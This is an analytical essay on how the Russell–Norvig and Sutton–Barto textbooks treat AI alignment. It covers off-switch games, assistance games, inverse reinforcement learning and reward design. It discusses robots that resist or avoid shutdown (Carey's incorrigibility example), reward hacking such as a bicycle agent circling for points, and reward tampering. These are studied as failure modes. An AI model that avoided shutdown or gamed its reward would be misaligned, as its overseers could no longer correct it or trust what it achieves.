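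The fourth edition changed the position of the alignment material more than its length. The value alignment problem now appears in the first five pages of the main text, whereas in the 2009 edition it first appeared in chapter 26. The section on what happens if AI succeeds, which ended the first edition and was still in the third, is no longer in the contents list. The last chapter now has only two sections, on AI components and AI architectures.

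The chapter numbers in the first two columns differ partly because the Global Edition puts probabilistic programming after the chapters on decisions. The ethics chapter is number 27 in the printed US book, which includes the computer vision chapter missing from Pearson's US web listing.

The same Pearson page advertises AI ethics and safety as "integrated throughout". The sections in the table fall in six of the 29 chapters, and the contents list has no heading on alignment or safety in the chapters on search, logic, planning or vision. Russell and Norvig do link chapter 1 to later technical sections, so "integrated" is fair, but "throughout" conflicts with what they admit about the technical material.

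### The ethics chapter

The chapter titled *Philosophical Foundations* in 2003 is now "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI", and its balance has shifted toward ethics. Philosophical questions about machine intelligence took up 13 pages in 2003. In the Global Edition they take up at most six, and ethics takes up to 20.

*Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety*, a set of course slides, goes through the seven topics in the ethics section:

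- **Weapons.** The slides use a United Nations definition of an autonomous weapon, which finds, selects and attacks human targets without supervision. They point out how little separates the navigation software of a drone that delivers pizza from that of one that delivers a bomb.
- **Surveillance and privacy.** Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that date of birth, gender and postcode are enough to identify 87 per cent of people in the United States, even without their names.
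- **Fairness.** The slides set out several definitions, including equal treatment of individuals, equal outcomes for groups, and equal opportunity for the qualified.
- **Trust.** This topic covers certification, audits and how much transparency a developer can provide.
- **Work.** The question is whether new jobs make up for the ones that automation removes, and how quickly the change happens.
- **Robot rights.** If a conscious robot could vote, someone might get more votes by copying its software.
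- **Safety.** Releasing a dangerous agent is unethical, and AI developers can borrow from safety engineering, an existing field. Software engineers have traditionally checked that a program is correct, which is different from checking that it is safe.

Most of this material concerns the ethics of present uses of AI. Only the last topic is mainly about safety in the sense of preventing a system from causing harm through the goals it pursues, although autonomous weapons also raise questions of human control.

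The safety material includes one technical proposal, the low-impact agent, which maximises its utility minus its total effect on the world. Suppose a hospital robot gains 2 units of utility by taking a shortcut that knocks over a trolley, and the damage counts as an effect of 5. The shortcut then scores −3, so the robot goes the long way round, even though nobody told it to avoid trolleys. But the effect is hard to measure. Delivering a drug that saves a patient's life changes the world far more than knocking over a trolley, and a robot with a crude measure would avoid both. The designers need to separate wanted effects from unwanted ones, which brings back much of the value alignment problem.

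### Objections to the framing

The standard model poorly describes how companies build language models. Developers train a network on text and then adjust it, without writing down an objective for the finished system to pursue. Russell told CNN that nobody knows whether such models have learned internal goals. Training a network to be uncertain about human goals is much harder than writing that uncertainty into a mathematical model of an agent. If developers cannot tell what goals a network has, they also cannot easily confirm that it has the right kind of uncertainty.

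A defender can reply that training still uses an objective, even if the trained system's goals differ from it. Gardels reports a conversation with Nils Gilman in which Russell describes recent reasoning models trained on "verified rewards", or rewards for answers that a program can check. Russell says that these models relentlessly seek their objective and will do whatever is necessary to achieve it. This reply supports the first chapter's diagnosis, and the chess machine is a better guide to such models than it was to the chatbots of 2023. The reply gives less support to the remedy, since developers would still have to train a model to be uncertain in the right way and then check that they had succeeded.

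Norvig's emphasis differs from Russell's. Foresight Institute's *AI*, a summary of a talk by Norvig, reports that he doesn't regard robots taking over the world as a critical problem and worries more about unintended effects and cheap surveillance for totalitarian governments. He agrees that the hard part of AI is deciding what to optimise, so the King Midas problem doesn't depend on the gorilla problem.

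He also argues that critics of maximising utility tend to ignore externalities, the effects on people outside a transaction, and that a broader view of utility tends to resolve the paradoxes they raise. This suggests that designers could keep the standard model and add the missing effects to the objective. That would work for the car that annoys other drivers, once someone has noticed the omission. But according to the first chapter, designers cannot anticipate every omission, and adding more effects to the objective doesn't solve that problem.

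Another objection is that the proposal imagines one person with one machine. Russell told Gilman that the heads of AI companies feel unable to stop alone, because their investors would replace them. The result could be bad even if every machine understood people's preferences correctly. Russell and Norvig recognise part of the problem, writing that people may lack consistent preferences, individually or as a group, so it may be unclear what AI systems should do for them.

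Russell lists several versions of this difficulty. For a group, he cites a result by the economist John Harsanyi. If people agree about how likely different futures are, any policy that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The result doesn't settle what the weights should be. Russell also suggests giving no weight to preferences that come from sadism or envy, which is a moral judgement that the machine cannot infer from behaviour alone. Other preferences adapt to circumstances, so a machine could satisfy people by changing what they want, and his three principles don't rule this out.

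## The mathematics of deferring to people in Russell and Norvig's fourth edition

Later in the book, Russell and Norvig support their first chapter's proposal with the mathematics of the off-switch game (which models whether a machine will let a person switch it off), assistance games, and inverse reinforcement learning. The main examples are small enough to solve by hand.

### The off-switch game

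A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the machine still has that reason when it works for a person and is unsure what that person wants. Russell and Norvig teach the paper's model through a hotel story that Russell also uses in *Human Compatible*.

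A robot called Robbie works as an assistant to Harriet and is considering booking her an expensive hotel. Let *u* be the value of the booking to Harriet once she has paid for it. Harriet knows *u*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It books the hotel, and Harriet gets *u*.
- **Switch itself off.** Nobody books the hotel, and Harriet gets 0.
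- **Defer.** It tells Harriet the plan and waits. She either lets it go ahead, which gives her *u*, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

The robot's payoff is whatever Harriet gets. Acting is therefore worth E[*u*] to it, the average of *u* under its beliefs, and switching itself off is worth 0. A rational Harriet lets the robot go ahead when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative, so deferring gives her the larger of *u* and 0, or max(*u*, 0). The theorem is that deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options:

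E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

This holds because max(*u*, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*u*] and 0.

The proof also shows that the robot strictly prefers to defer when it gives some probability to *u* being positive and some to *u* being negative. Deferring beats acting by the average loss that Harriet prevents, which is above zero only if *u* might be negative. It beats switching off by the average gain that she allows, which is above zero only if *u* might be positive. If the robot rules out either possibility, deferring ties with at least one of the other options.

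In the book's example, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so acting is worth 10 on average. There is a 60 per cent chance that *u* is positive, in which case it averages 30, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40 per cent of cases in which Harriet prevents an average loss of 20. If the range were −60 to 40, a robot that couldn't ask would switch itself off and get 0, while deferring would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8.

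Russell and Norvig place this material directly after a section on the value of information, which includes the theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Harriet's choice is information about whether *u* is positive. Without that information, the robot's uncertainty would not be enough to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the robot believed that the switch went off at random 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because of lightning. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the value of acting. The robot is as uncertain as before and the switch goes off as often, but a random shutdown gives it no information about *u*.

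With the same numbers, if asking causes Harriet *c* units of annoyance, deferring is worth 18 − *c*, and the robot asks only if *c* is below 8. Russell thinks this is how it should be, and adds that if Harriet hates interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised when the robot occasionally does things she doesn't like.

### Testing "if and only if"

Russell and Norvig write in chapter 1 that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. Both the "if" and the "only if" need qualifying.

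The "if" half is wrong even within the game. Suppose the robot thinks *u* is somewhere between 10 and 60. It is quite uncertain about what Harriet wants, but acting and deferring are both worth 35, so it gains nothing by asking, and if asking had even a slight downside, it would act alone. The robot gains from deferring only if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, not just how good it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this condition correctly in their theorem, so the problem in chapter 1 is loose wording.

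The "only if" half holds in the game. If the robot knows *u* and Harriet is rational, she will do exactly what the robot would have done, so deferring brings neither gain nor loss, and the robot has no reason to disable its switch. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that waiting is optimal for a robot that knows *u* only if Harriet is rational. If there is any chance that she will make the wrong choice, the robot does better by ignoring her.

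Outside the game, the "only if" claim is false. If designers gave a machine 1,000 points whenever a person switched it off, it would have a strong incentive to allow this, even with no uncertainty about the human objective. This would be a bad design, since the machine might provoke people into pressing the switch, but it is a counterexample to a claim about machines in general.

The result therefore depends on several assumptions. The machine's only aim is to serve the person, so it has no other reason to comply. The person is rational and knows the value of the action, and the machine's prior (its beliefs before the person decides) is correct. Asking has no downside. The person's decision is also the machine's only source of further information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If it had other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn more about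 *u*, and then decide for itself.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the value of *u*. Deferring is worth 18 when she chooses correctly. When she chooses wrongly, she blocks every good booking and allows every bad one, which is worth 0.4 × −20 = −8. On average, deferring is worth

18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*

This is more than 10 as long as *e* is below about 31 per cent, so the robot will defer even to a fairly careless Harriet. For a more confident robot, which believes that *u* lies between −5 and 60, acting is worth 27.5, and it defers only if *e* is below about 0.7 per cent.

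Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which Harriet is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. The probability that she lets the robot go ahead is

π(*u*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*/β))

where β measures how noisy her choices are. As β approaches zero she always chooses correctly, and as it becomes very large her choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, she allows a booking that would cost her 30 units about 5 per cent of the time, and one that would cost her 1 unit about 48 per cent of the time.

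If the robot's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*u*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*u*) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with *u*, and *C* is the event that Harriet overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from her choices depending on *u*, and it is larger when the robot is less certain. The last term is the loss if she overruled the robot at random. If the gain is smaller than the loss, the robot shouldn't defer.

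Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. That conclusion is sensible for a toddler, but the same calculation applies to an adult whom the machine wrongly rates as unreliable. Whether the machine obeys people therefore depends partly on its estimate of their competence.

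Later work has changed the model of the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats *u* as a random draw by nature and lets the robot doubt whether the person is rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends a signal about their preferences, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate *u* from the signal. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. This supports the "only if" half of the textbook's claim in a more complex model, but the toddler example shows why uncertainty isn't sufficient.

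Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that receives noisy evidence about a customer's preferences. The robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible.

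### Assistance games

The off-switch game is one move by each player. Assistance games generalise it to longer interactions, in which the person can teach and the robot can learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced them under the name in that title. A game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
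- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible preferences, with the true one, θ, visible only to the person;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players share;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. Finding the best pair would be extremely slow in a general game where each side has private information. In an assistance game the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the problem to a much easier one, a decision problem for a single agent that can't see everything, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. There is always a best pair in which the robot's policy depends only on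 the current state and its belief about θ, and the person's policy depends on those and θ itself. The reduced problem can still be hard to solve.

Their example, which Russell calls the paperclip game, has two rounds. Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the first round, Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and, in the second round, makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

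Suppose Harriet makes two of whichever item she prefers, as she would if she were working alone, and one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot sees two paperclips, it can infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1. The expected value of θ is then 0.75, so the robot makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average. It makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

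Harriet can do better once she takes these replies into account:

| Harriet makes | The robot replies with | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

She is indifferent between the first two rows when 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, the other threshold is 41/92, or about 0.446. She should make one of each when θ is between these values. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each gives her 0.02 less in the first round but raises her total from 46.92 to 51.

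The robot now has to check its replies against her new behaviour. If she makes two paperclips, θ is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.777. Making 90 paperclips is then worth about 69.9, 50 of each is worth 50, and 90 staples is worth about 20.1. If she makes one of each, the robot's average estimate of θ is 0.5, so 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of either item is worth 45. The case of two staples mirrors that of two paperclips. Neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs, so this is an equilibrium.

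Russell concludes that the robot never learns θ exactly but still acts just as it would if it knew, which is very nearly true. A robot that knew θ would switch to 90 paperclips only when 90θ is more than 50, which means θ is above about 0.556. Russell's robot also makes 90 paperclips when θ is between 0.554 and 0.556, where 50 of each would be slightly better. Counting the matching gap on the staple side, this affects about one value of θ in 400, and the loss is never more than about 0.11.

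He also writes that there is only one equilibrium, but a reversed code gives another. Harriet could make two staples to signal that she wants paperclips, and two paperclips to signal that she wants staples. If the robot understood this, making two staples would be worth 2(1 − θ) + 90θ, or 2 + 88θ, which is more than 51 when θ is above about 0.557. The robot's replies would again be the best available. Harriet's average total would be about 68.3, compared with about 69.3 for the ordinary code.

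The coordination problem hardly matters for paperclips, because the ordinary code is better and more natural. It matters more in general, because a robot that expects one code will confidently do the wrong thing when a person uses another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for later work. For their best pair of policies, they assume that both players can agree on a plan before Harriet learns θ.

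An experiment tested whether teaching also helps in a less artificial task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot tried to infer which areas had high rewards, and the robot then moved on its own. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots that saw instructive demonstrations made better choices afterwards than robots that saw expert ones. The simulated person was programmed with the robot's learning method, so the experiment shows how useful good teaching could be, but not whether real people teach this way.

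### Inverse reinforcement learning

Russell came to inverse reinforcement learning in 1997 while trying to simulate how insects move. The team knew how flies and cockroaches behaved but didn't know what the insects were optimising, so they had no reward to train with.

One way to infer a reward from behaviour is with Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior over possible preferences and updates it after seeing the person take action *a*:

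P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) P(θ)

The robot needs P(*a* | θ), the probability that someone with preferences θ would take that action. If it assumed that people always choose the best action, a single slip would rule out their true preferences for good. The noisily rational model avoids this by making better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(*a* | θ) ∝ exp(λ*Q*(*a*; θ))

*Q*(*a*; θ) is the value of action *a* to a person with preferences θ, and λ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. For two options, this has the same form as Harriet's choice in the noisy off-switch game, with λ in place of 1/β.

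Russell has an example in which Harriet accepts a window seat on a plane. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that an aisle seat is worth 2 units more to her than a window seat, the same, or 2 units less. With λ = 1, the probabilities that she takes the window seat in these three cases are about 12, 50 and 88 per cent. After seeing her take it, the robot still gives an 8 per cent probability that she prefers the aisle, with 33 per cent that she has no preference and 59 per cent that she prefers the window.

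If λ is 0, the robot treats behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. In their grid experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a very high λ also made learning worse, because many different preferences then led to the same best path. The robot made the best choices afterwards when λ was intermediate.

Even when a robot observes behaviour perfectly, many different rewards can explain it. Doubling the value of every option, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which is best, and reward shaping in reinforcement learning also relies on changes to the reward that don't affect the best behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. The noisily rational model doesn't remove the ambiguity, because doubling *Q* has the same effect as doubling λ. The robot can't distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses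 carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully, although mistakes matter more to the first person.

Some goals are also hard to distinguish because they call for the same action. Suppose a nurse can reach the laboratory only by the left corridor but can reach the pharmacy by either corridor, and the robot thinks the two destinations are equally likely. If it sees her go left, the probability that she is heading for the laboratory rises to 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds. It can't rise further on that evidence, even if she always takes a best route. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit, which it calls an inference ceiling.

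This ambiguity is often harmless when the robot only has to do the same task. Russell notes that some algorithms are formally guaranteed to learn enough to perform as well as the person they observe, and Pieter Abbeel's group used the approach to teach model helicopters aerobatics. The ambiguity can matter in new situations, where rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can lead to different actions.

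Assistance games also correct two simplifications in inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game the reward belongs to the person, so the robot makes coffee for them. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, whereas a surgeon teaching a student will slow down, explain and point out mistakes to avoid. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person's best move is sometimes to wait. Someone cooking alone would waste time by waiting, but here picking up an ingredient could mislead the robot about which recipe the person wants.

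### When the robot's beliefs or reward are wrong

All three pieces of mathematics assume that the person's true preferences are among the possibilities the robot considers. Russell shows what can happen when they aren't. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88, but the robot is certain that paperclips are worth between 25 and 75 cents to her. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she sensibly refuses. If she valued paperclips at 25 cents and staples at 75, refusing would be a mistake that cost her 25 cents. At 30 and 70, it would cost her 50. In the noisily rational model, smaller mistakes are more likely, so the robot's estimate moves towards 25 cents, and after enough refusals it is almost certain of a false value.

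A robot that has become certain in this way no longer gains anything by asking. It has a fixed, wrong objective, like a machine built on the standard model. Learning the truth also reduces the robot's incentive to defer, but Russell regards that case as benign, because Harriet would never want to switch off a robot that does exactly what she would have done.

Russell's remedy is for designers to give some probability to every logically possible preference. This is difficult because people may care about things the designers never listed. A robot managing the climate might know that Harriet cares about sea levels and rainfall but not that she cares about the colour of the sky, and turn the sky orange to improve the other two. Russell would like robots to infer that something is missing from their list when they can't otherwise explain a person's choices. When he wrote *Human Compatible*, he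 knew of no working example of this.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programming error instead. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. With 10 per cent probability, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends.

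Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and can learn from the person, but no value of θ would make stopping look better to it. The error and θ = 1 coincide 5 per cent of the time, which causes an average loss of 2.5 units. The person gains at most 2 in the other cases, so they are better off not playing.

Carey then tries several repairs:

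- **Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown order.** The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the order works, the faulty one does so and the losses return.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** A working robot now shuts down as well, so the person gets nothing.
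- **A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by staying on.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate rather than estimating it, so the example doesn't show how likely such failures are. But it does show that uncertainty about θ doesn't protect against errors elsewhere in the robot's model of what people want. People need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, but the theorem applies only if the robot's beliefs and reward function are right. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module, which designers have verified, is correct.

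Defenders of assistance games have a reasonable answer to part of this. Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a reason to get around a prohibition will generally find a way, as people do with tax law, so it is better to build a machine that wants to defer. Carey's robot that avoids its shutdown button shows the same problem. But Russell's answer doesn't help if a bug stops the machine from wanting to defer. The two approaches guard against different failures, and designers could use both. Russell also warns that a proof of safety may succeed only because its assumptions are unrealistically strong.

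### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops the assumption that Harriet knows everything relevant to her decision. It keeps the other assumptions: Harriet is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty, and both players want the same thing.

In their example, Harriet wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the robot doesn't. The robot knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job, but Harriet doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

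| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so Harriet refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall value is 1.

The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Harriet still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0, and the overall value is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which Harriet would have blocked because she couldn't tell it apart from code that crashes her computer. Under the best policy, the robot therefore acts without asking Harriet half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

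Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if it knows nothing that Harriet doesn't. If Harriet knows nothing that the robot doesn't, the robot never needs to defer. This is awkward for the original argument, because people worry most about being able to switch off machines that know more than they do. Narrowing the gap doesn't reliably help either. In some games, giving Harriet more information, or the robot less, makes the robot defer less often under the best policy.

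A defender can reply that Harriet benefits from this. More information never lowers the value that the best policy gives her, and the robot skips the question only when doing so is better for her on average. If the payoffs and probabilities are right, she would choose the same policy herself. But if they are wrong, as in Carey's example, a robot that doesn't ask gives her no chance to catch the mistake. Deference then has a value that the game's payoffs leave out, and Garber and colleagues conclude that designers have to weigh the payoff against the incentive to defer.

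In the file example, the robot could tell Harriet which kind of code it has. She would then make every decision correctly, and the value would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that Harriet can always safely make the final decision if the robot can pass on everything it has observed. When it can pass on only part, communication sometimes makes the robot defer less.

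## Sutton and Barto: reward design in the 1998 and 2018 editions

The agent in *Reinforcement Learning* receives its reward, rather than having to work out what it is as in an assistance game, and most of the book is about how to collect as much of it as possible. This is the standard model in its plainest form, so the most important safety problem for Sutton and Barto's students is reward misspecification. The 1998 edition covers it in a paragraph and an exercise. The 2018 edition keeps both and adds two sections to the last chapter, one on designing rewards and one on the future of AI.

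### Goals as rewards

Section 3.2 is called "Goals and Rewards" in both editions. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is its discounted total reward:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because it considers only the next reward.

In 1998 Sutton and Barto wrote that using a reward signal to formalise goals might look limiting but had proved flexible. In 2018 they named the idea the reward hypothesis and stated it more boldly, writing that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward.

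This means that a suitable reward exists, but a designer may not be able to find it. Even its existence is open to doubt. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to make as many deliveries as possible, with no more than a 1 per cent chance of a collision on any day. A fast route gives 10 deliveries and a 2 per cent chance of a collision, and a slow route gives 6 deliveries and no collisions. The robot does best by tossing a coin each morning to choose its route, for an average of 8 deliveries and a 1 per cent chance of a collision. But no reward for deliveries and collisions can make the coin toss the single best choice, because its expected reward is the average of the two routes' expected rewards, and an average can't be higher than both. Sutton and Barto leave room for such doubts in an exercise in both editions, where they ask whether their framework can usefully represent all goal-directed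 learning and whether students can think of clear exceptions.

### The warning about chess

Section 3.2 also contains the book's main advice on rewards, which Sutton and Barto hardly changed between editions. They call it critical that rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished". A chess program should get a reward only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing.

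Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and each captured piece a bonus of *b*. Winning with 4 captures earns 1 + 4*b*, and losing with 12 captures earns −1 + 12*b*. If *b* is above 0.25, the loss earns more, so the agent would choose it over the win. Sutton and Barto conclude that the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. In a footnote, they recommend putting knowledge about how to play into the agent's initial policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its initial estimates of how good each position is.

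Rewarding only the win doesn't make every chess program safe, since Russell and Norvig's blackmailing chess machine has exactly that objective.

An exercise in both editions asks students to diagnose a bad reward. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that the robot doesn't improve. Sutton and Barto ask what is going wrong, and whether the designer has communicated the goal. The robot receives a total reward of 1 whether it escapes after 10 steps or 10,000, so escaping faster doesn't increase its reward. A reward of −1 per step fixes this, because the totals become −10 and −10,000.

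Some of the book's examples are less careful. In the 1998 edition, a can-collecting robot earns +1 for each can collected "and confirmed as empty". Sutton and Barto dropped those words in the 2018 edition, so a robot that takes full cans from people's desks would earn just as much. They also report that researchers have trained robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion, which a robot might earn by lunging or rolling.

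In 2018, Sutton and Barto also made a more important cut. They removed the end of the 1998 section 3.2, which explained why the reward comes from outside the agent. In that passage they wrote that the agent should have only imperfect control over its ultimate goal, and should not be able to "simply decree" that it has received the reward. They therefore drew the agent's boundary at the limit of its control, so that even a robot's battery and limbs can count as part of its environment. In the 2018 edition they still describe the reward as passing from the environment to the agent.

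The passage comes close to the problem of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward. The boundary between agent and environment is a modelling choice, so it doesn't physically prevent such interference. If a computer in the next room calculates a robot's reward, that computer is part of the environment. The robot can't set its reward directly, but it may learn to reach the computer and tamper with it.

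### Sparse rewards and the bicycle

In the new section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals", Sutton and Barto discuss the sparse reward problem. An agent rewarded only for reaching the final goal may almost never reach it, and so have nothing to learn from. If a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row, random behaviour succeeds once in about a million attempts. In 1961, Marvin Minsky called the resulting aimless wandering the "plateau problem".

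Designers are tempted to add rewards for progress along the way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published a well-known example of what can go wrong. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Sutton and Barto thank Randløv for comments on drafts of their first edition.

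Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Each lap of a circle 40 metres across takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then back, earning about 40 points. Without discounting, circling has earned more than the direct route after 26 laps, and its total keeps growing. If reaching the goal earns a 400-point bonus, circling takes another 10 laps to get ahead.

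The obvious repair is to subtract a point for every metre of retreat. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised it as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over a path from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ, these additions come to

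γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because the agent gains each one on arrival and loses it on departure. With γ = 1, a loop that ends where it began adds Φ(*s*₀) − Φ(*s*₀) = 0, so the bicycle gains 40 points on one half of the circle and loses them on the other.

With γ below 1, a single lap doesn't come to exactly zero, but circling still brings no advantage. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so an endless ride collects −Φ(*s*₀) in total. A ride that finishes at the goal, where Φ is zero, collects the same amount. Since every behaviour gets the same addition, the best one stays the best.

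For the same reason, the method can't repair a bad original reward. If the potential is zero at the end of the shift, the hospital robot that hands over one parcel thirty times still scores 20 points more than one that works as intended, because shaping adds the same amount to both totals. The guarantee covers only the best behaviour, not what a learner finds in limited time, so a badly chosen potential can still slow learning or lead the learner to settle for something worse.

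Sutton and Barto mention potential-based shaping only in the notes at the end of chapter 17. There they cite a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that it is equivalent to a simpler method, which they teach in the main text. The designer leaves the reward alone and gives the agent a first guess *v*₀(*s*) at the value of each state:

*v̂*(*s*, **w**) = **w**ᵀ**x**(*s*) + *v*₀(*s*)

Here **x**(*s*) is a list of numbers that describe the state, and the agent learns the weights **w** from experience. If the agent started with a guess that states near the goal are good, it would at first steer the bicycle towards them. If it rode in circles instead, it would receive no actual reward, and its estimates would fall.

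Sutton and Barto use "shaping" on its own to mean the psychologist B. F. Skinner's technique for training animals, in which the trainer starts with an easy task and changes the reward as the learner improves. The trainer might first reward an agent learning to ride a bicycle for staying upright, then for riding a short distance, and finally only for reaching the goal. Shaping resembles the subgoal rewards that section 3.2 warns against, but its subgoals are temporary, and training should end with the reward for the original task.

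### When the best reward isn't the designer's goal

Sutton and Barto describe most reward design as informal trial and error. If the agent learns the wrong thing, the designer adjusts the reward and tries again. Section 17.4 also covers inverse reinforcement learning and a way of automating the designer's search. In the automated search, a program proposes a reward, an agent learns from it, and the program scores the agent's behaviour by a "high-level" objective meant to express what the designer really wants, then tries another reward.

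In experiments with this method, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto found in 2009 that intuition isn't always enough to find a good reward. Sutton and Barto conclude from this work that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's. Because an agent has limited time, computing power and information, it may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. They compare this to how evolution gave animals a liking for certain tastes, since animals can't measure the nutritional value of most foods.

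Sutton and Barto acknowledge that a taste that served our ancestors well may harm us in a different environment. A substitute goal likewise works only while it stays correlated with the real one, and distribution shift can break the correlation. Detecting this failure would depend on the high-level objective, so the designer still has to specify that objective correctly.

Chapter 16 has an example of a substitute goal from business, although Sutton and Barto don't present it as a warning. Georgios Theocharous and colleagues at Adobe trained systems to choose which offers a bank's website showed customers, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. One system maximised the chance of an immediate click, and the other maximised clicks per visitor over repeated visits, an approach that can lead customers "down a sales funnel". Each did best on its own measure, and Adobe made the long-term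 method part of its marketing software. Sutton and Barto explain the difference between the two measures well, but they don't ask whether either reflects what is good for the customer.

### The closing section on safety

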